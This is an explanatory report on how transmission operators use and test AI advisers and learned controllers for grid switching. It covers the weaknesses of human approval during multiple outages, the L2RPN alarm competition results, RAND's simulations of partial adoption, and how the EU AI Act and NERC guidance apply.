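No transmission operator appears to let a learned controller switch its grid without human approval. The operators that have described their plans use or test software that makes forecasts, sorts alarms or recommends actions, and a person makes the decision. Human approval protects the grid least when several lines fail at once, because control-room staff have little time to check the software's advice. From December 2027, EU law will treat some of this software as high-risk, but it is unclear whether that includes programs that only recommend switching.

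### What operators use and test

RTE has worked on an assistant for its operators since at least 2020. That year, *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier et al., 2020) argued that operators had to handle more information, uncertainty and coordination than existing control-room software could support. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, set up a working group on the subject in 2022, partly because operators' mental load was growing.

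RTE and the Dutch-German operator TenneT are partners in AI4REALNET, an EU research project with a budget of about €4 million that runs until March 2027. Its software for grids, AINETUS, includes reinforcement-learning controllers, a neural network that estimates line flows, functions that predict when a controller will fail, and a screen on which operators can adopt the software's suggestions. In the presentation *AINETUS*, Bessa (2026) names Grid2Op as the test environment, so that simulator's gaps also limit what the tests can show. Bessa planned to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, which is a step towards a trial but does not by itself connect the software to a live grid. The presentation contains no measurements of how operators perform with the software.

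AI4REALNET also studies how to move the assistant from simulation to real operation. This includes having it alert the operator when limited data prevent full autonomy, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. The researchers are therefore working towards controllers that act under supervision as well as ones that advise.

In TenneT's separate Control Room of the Future project, the contractor Artelys (2024) is developing a tool that recommends grid layouts for the following day. Operators have hours to check such a plan, but it cannot account for lines that fail unexpectedly on the day itself. Artelys also leads AIRGo, a project with RTE that aims to help human operators avoid blackouts, according to AIODP, a European platform for AI research.

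Employees of the German operator 50Hertz and of Britain's system operator helped write the RL2Grid benchmark. This shows interest in learned controllers, but not that either company runs one. 50Hertz belongs to Elia Group, whose topology program recommends layouts without a learned policy. Transmission operators also helped develop a second simulated benchmark, for teams of controllers, described in *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026).

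Several newer tools use language models and have little in common with a switching policy, so even if they work well, their record will be poor evidence for the safety of a controller that switches lines. EPRI (2026), an American research institute for the power industry, offers a program that ranks control-room alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has presented GridCompanion, which helps control-room staff with analysis, runs on the operator's own computers and does not intervene in the grid (VDE, 2026). California's grid operator is piloting generative AI, starting with management of planned outages and repairs, according to Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, which relies on the vendor's announcement.

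Other American operators are cautious. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as a source of forecasts and real-time recommendations for operators. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, concluded from its own experiments that machine learning has enormous potential, which will take time to realise.

The US national laboratories have studied more direct forms of control. HADREC, a research project that PNNL lists among its control-room work, applies deep reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control. Such a controller has only seconds to act, so nobody could approve each action. In another research project, NREL has studied eGridGPT, a language model for the electric grid.

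### How an adviser can fail when several lines are out

Suppose two lines fail and a third is overloaded. A learned controller advising the operator recommends a switching action within seconds. The operator needs eight minutes to check it and another four to carry it out, but the overloaded line trips after ten, as it would under Grid2Op's default rules. The operator would then be completing an action chosen for a grid that still had that line in service. In the Southwest blackout of 2011, the first two transformers tripped only 37 seconds after the original line. With that little time, an operator could only follow the advice unchecked or ignore it.

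A good record on ordinary days can also lead operators to trust the adviser too much. Suppose it makes 20 recommendations a day and is right 99% of the time in ordinary conditions but only 60% of the time after multiple outages, which account for one recommendation in 1,000. In a year, about 76 of its 7,300 recommendations will be wrong, and only about three of those errors will follow multiple outages. The adviser will still be right about 99% of the time overall, and the operator will have almost no chance to learn that it is much less reliable in an emergency.

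Operators who mostly approve a learned controller's recommendations will get less practice at finding remedies themselves. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) warns of an "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which operators stop following the grid closely because the automation works so well. If they suddenly have to take over, they may not know what the problem is or where it started. Regular simulator training without the controller would help, especially if it included multiple outages.

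Finally, an adviser may give no warning that it cannot handle a situation. A neural network that chooses among 200 actions will still rank all 200 when none of them works. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm software failed, and its operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. They would be at least as likely to make this mistake with an adviser that kept making confident recommendations.

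### Getting a controller to call for help

The 2021 L2RPN competition tested whether controllers could predict their own failures. The controllers ran a 36-substation grid for 24 separate weeks and could send an alarm naming one of three areas. Marot and colleagues counted an alarm as valid only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the collapse, ideally 35, so that an operator would have time to study the problem. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

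To discourage constant alarms, the designers gave each controller an "attention budget" to represent the operator's limited attention. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered at 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. A controller with a full budget could send three alarms in quick succession but then had to wait 16 hours for the next.

A controller scored 100 for a week without a collapse and −200 for a collapse without a valid alarm. If it collapsed after a valid alarm, the published scores fit the formula

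$$S = 100\left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{25}\right)^2\right)F$$

where d is the number of minutes between the alarm and the ideal time. F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. (Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but that version does not reproduce their scores.) An alarm 40 minutes before the collapse is five minutes from the ideal, so it scores 96 for the right area and 64 for the wrong one. The scores therefore reveal which alarms named the right area.

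| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Collapses with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid alarms that named the right area | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Collapses with an alarm only 10 minutes before | 3 | 3 |
| Collapses with the closest alarm over an hour before | 0 | 1 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

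Only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, so an operator who trusted the location would usually have looked in the wrong part of the grid. Random guesses among the three areas would have averaged three correct. The success rates for timing are uncertain because there were so few collapses. The winner's five successes out of eight are consistent with a true rate from about 24% to 91%.

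Most alarms did not precede a collapse. The winner ran the grid for about 132 days in total and sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 83 alarms, of which about five were valid warnings. Some of the others may have been reasonable, because the controller could have come close to failure and recovered. But an operator who investigated every alarm would have found an impending collapse only about once in 17 times, and might have started to ignore the alarms.

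In six of the seven collapses without a valid alarm, an alarm came only ten minutes before the collapse, which was too late to count. Marot and colleagues report that these late alarms often came right after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. The controllers were therefore worst at warning of failures caused by sudden outages. The opponent disconnected only one line at a time, from a list of ten, and two simultaneous losses would probably leave even less time.

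Some of the well-timed alarms were also partly luck. In two of the weeks, both controllers sent their last alarm at about the right time, but then ran out of budget and would probably have sent more otherwise. In another week, the runner-up sent its last alarm more than an hour before the collapse, then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout. An operator who took over at the end would have had to understand this unfamiliar layout as well as the original problem.

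Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on 24 scenarios, each a month long. The first rule sent an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack and sent an alarm if this would cause a serious overload.

| Controller | Collapses correctly predicted, first rule | Collapses correctly predicted, second rule |
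|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Searches for remedies by simulation | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The alarm rules worked better with the controller that did nothing, because an overload that nobody fixes usually gets worse. The search-based controller fixed many overloads itself, so the rules raised unnecessary alarms, and its remaining failures were harder to predict. An alarm based only on the state of the grid therefore becomes less useful as the controller improves. The alarm also has to predict whether the controller can fix the problem.

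No human operators took part in the competition, so no one stepped in to help when a controller raised an alarm. The results show how often the controllers gave warning, but not whether a person could have used the warning to save the grid. Marot and colleagues concluded that even the best controllers were not yet trustworthy enough, and expected operators to remain in charge for the foreseeable future.

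### When only some operators have AI

A program that helps one control room could cause problems for its neighbours. The research institute RAND ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, giving AI to an increasing number of operators. The grid performed well at first, but less so once a "critical mass" of operators had AI. RAND explains that these operators chose from a much wider range of actions, and that operators without AI struggled to understand and respond to their unexpected moves.

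Suppose operator A's program relieves an overload by changing the grid's layout, which pushes 60 MW onto operator B's network. B has never seen this layout and redispatches generators to push the flow back. A's program then detects a new overload and chooses another layout. Each decision is reasonable given what the operator can see, but together they keep power flows swinging back and forth.

RAND's summary does not describe the grid model or how the simulated operators make decisions. It also omits the share of operators that made up the critical mass, the performance measure, and the size of the decline. The summary is therefore better evidence that the effect is possible than that it would occur at a particular level of adoption. The result probably depends on how much the operators without AI know about their neighbours' plans, and on whether they can learn to expect unusual actions.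 It is also unclear whether performance would recover if every operator had AI.

Real operators coordinate more than the example above suggests. In Europe, they share grid models and agree on remedial actions that affect each other's grids. In parts of North America, a central organisation oversees several utilities. If operators announced the AI's actions before carrying them out, their neighbours would have less reason to be surprised. But announcing actions takes time, and in 2011 neighbouring companies did not know which of each other's lines and transformers had tripped. The effect RAND found seems most likely to apply in a fast-moving emergency, when operators cannot explain their actions to one another.

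RAND found more favourable results for AI outside the control room. In a model of one very cold week in Europe, programs that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Larger reserves could help a grid survive the loss of generators, but this study did not test switching after line failures.

### When the EU AI Act applies

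The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in the management and operation of the electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The developer determines the intended purpose. Software meant solely to assist users, optimise performance or automate work does not have a safety function, according to the regulation's introductory text.

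The European Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications on 19 May 2026 (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Another condition in the draft, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, is that the company using the software must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same program could therefore be high-risk at one company but not at another.

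The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples for electricity grids.

| Purpose of the software | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detect anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Detect anomalies for a human operator to check | No |
| Warn the control room of a likely outage so that operators can act | No |
| Forecast electricity demand | No |
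| Forecast imbalances between generation and demand, under human supervision | No |

The first two examples are hard to tell apart, since an operator who checks anomalies may well use them to decide on grid stability. The draft predates the amended definition, so the boundary may be different in the final guidelines.

None of the Commission's examples is a program that recommends or carries out line switching. The closest comes from road traffic, where the Commission counts software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk but excludes software that only analyses traffic flow. A controller that switches lines by itself to prevent a blackout would very probably be high-risk.

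An adviser is harder to classify. Its developer could describe it as a tool for optimising the grid. The Commission excludes outage warnings partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage, but that reasoning doesn't fit a switching recommendation, since an operator who follows a bad one can overload another line. An adviser can be high-risk even if a person makes the decision, because the Commission's first example for electricity grids is software that only supports decisions. An adviser meant for emergencies therefore seems more likely to be high-risk than one that plans cheaper layouts for the next day.

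High-risk systems must meet the obligations in Articles 8 to 27 of the Act, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* lists risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment among the main duties. The European Union's 2026 regulation indicates that, of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, independent assessment bodies currently cover only biometric systems. This suggests that the developer of a grid controller would assess its own product.

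These duties are meant to address problems relevant to learned controllers, such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack, but they do not specify how many simultaneous line losses a controller must survive. Technical standards could add detail, but they are late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the obligations. For safety components in electricity supply, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

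A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Learned controllers may need retraining whenever the operator builds a line or changes a substation. If retraining counts as a significant design change, a controller would soon lose the exemption; otherwise, an operator could keep updating an early controller for years without meeting the new requirements.

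The rules for operating the grid apply alongside the AI Act. A controller that responds automatically to particular outages might also count as a special protection scheme, in which case the operator would have to verify its reliability and study what happens if it fails. The Act allows developers to test high-risk systems in real conditions, with safeguards. An operator could use such a test to compare a controller's proposed actions with those of its staff, without connecting the controller to the switches.

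### What NERC has said

NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. In it, NERC recognises the growing complexity of running the grid and the rapid increase in AI research and products, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. NERC focused on how AI could support reliability in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, its response to a US Department of Energy request for information.

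Neither document is a mandatory standard. NERC's existing standards apply to the companies that plan and run the grid, so a company that overloads its lines on a program's advice would presumably remain responsible. RAND recommends that regulators go further by requiring power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system and by setting up controlled environments for testing it. Mandatory reports would make it clearer what control rooms use, since much of the public information now comes from vendors, contractors and research projects.
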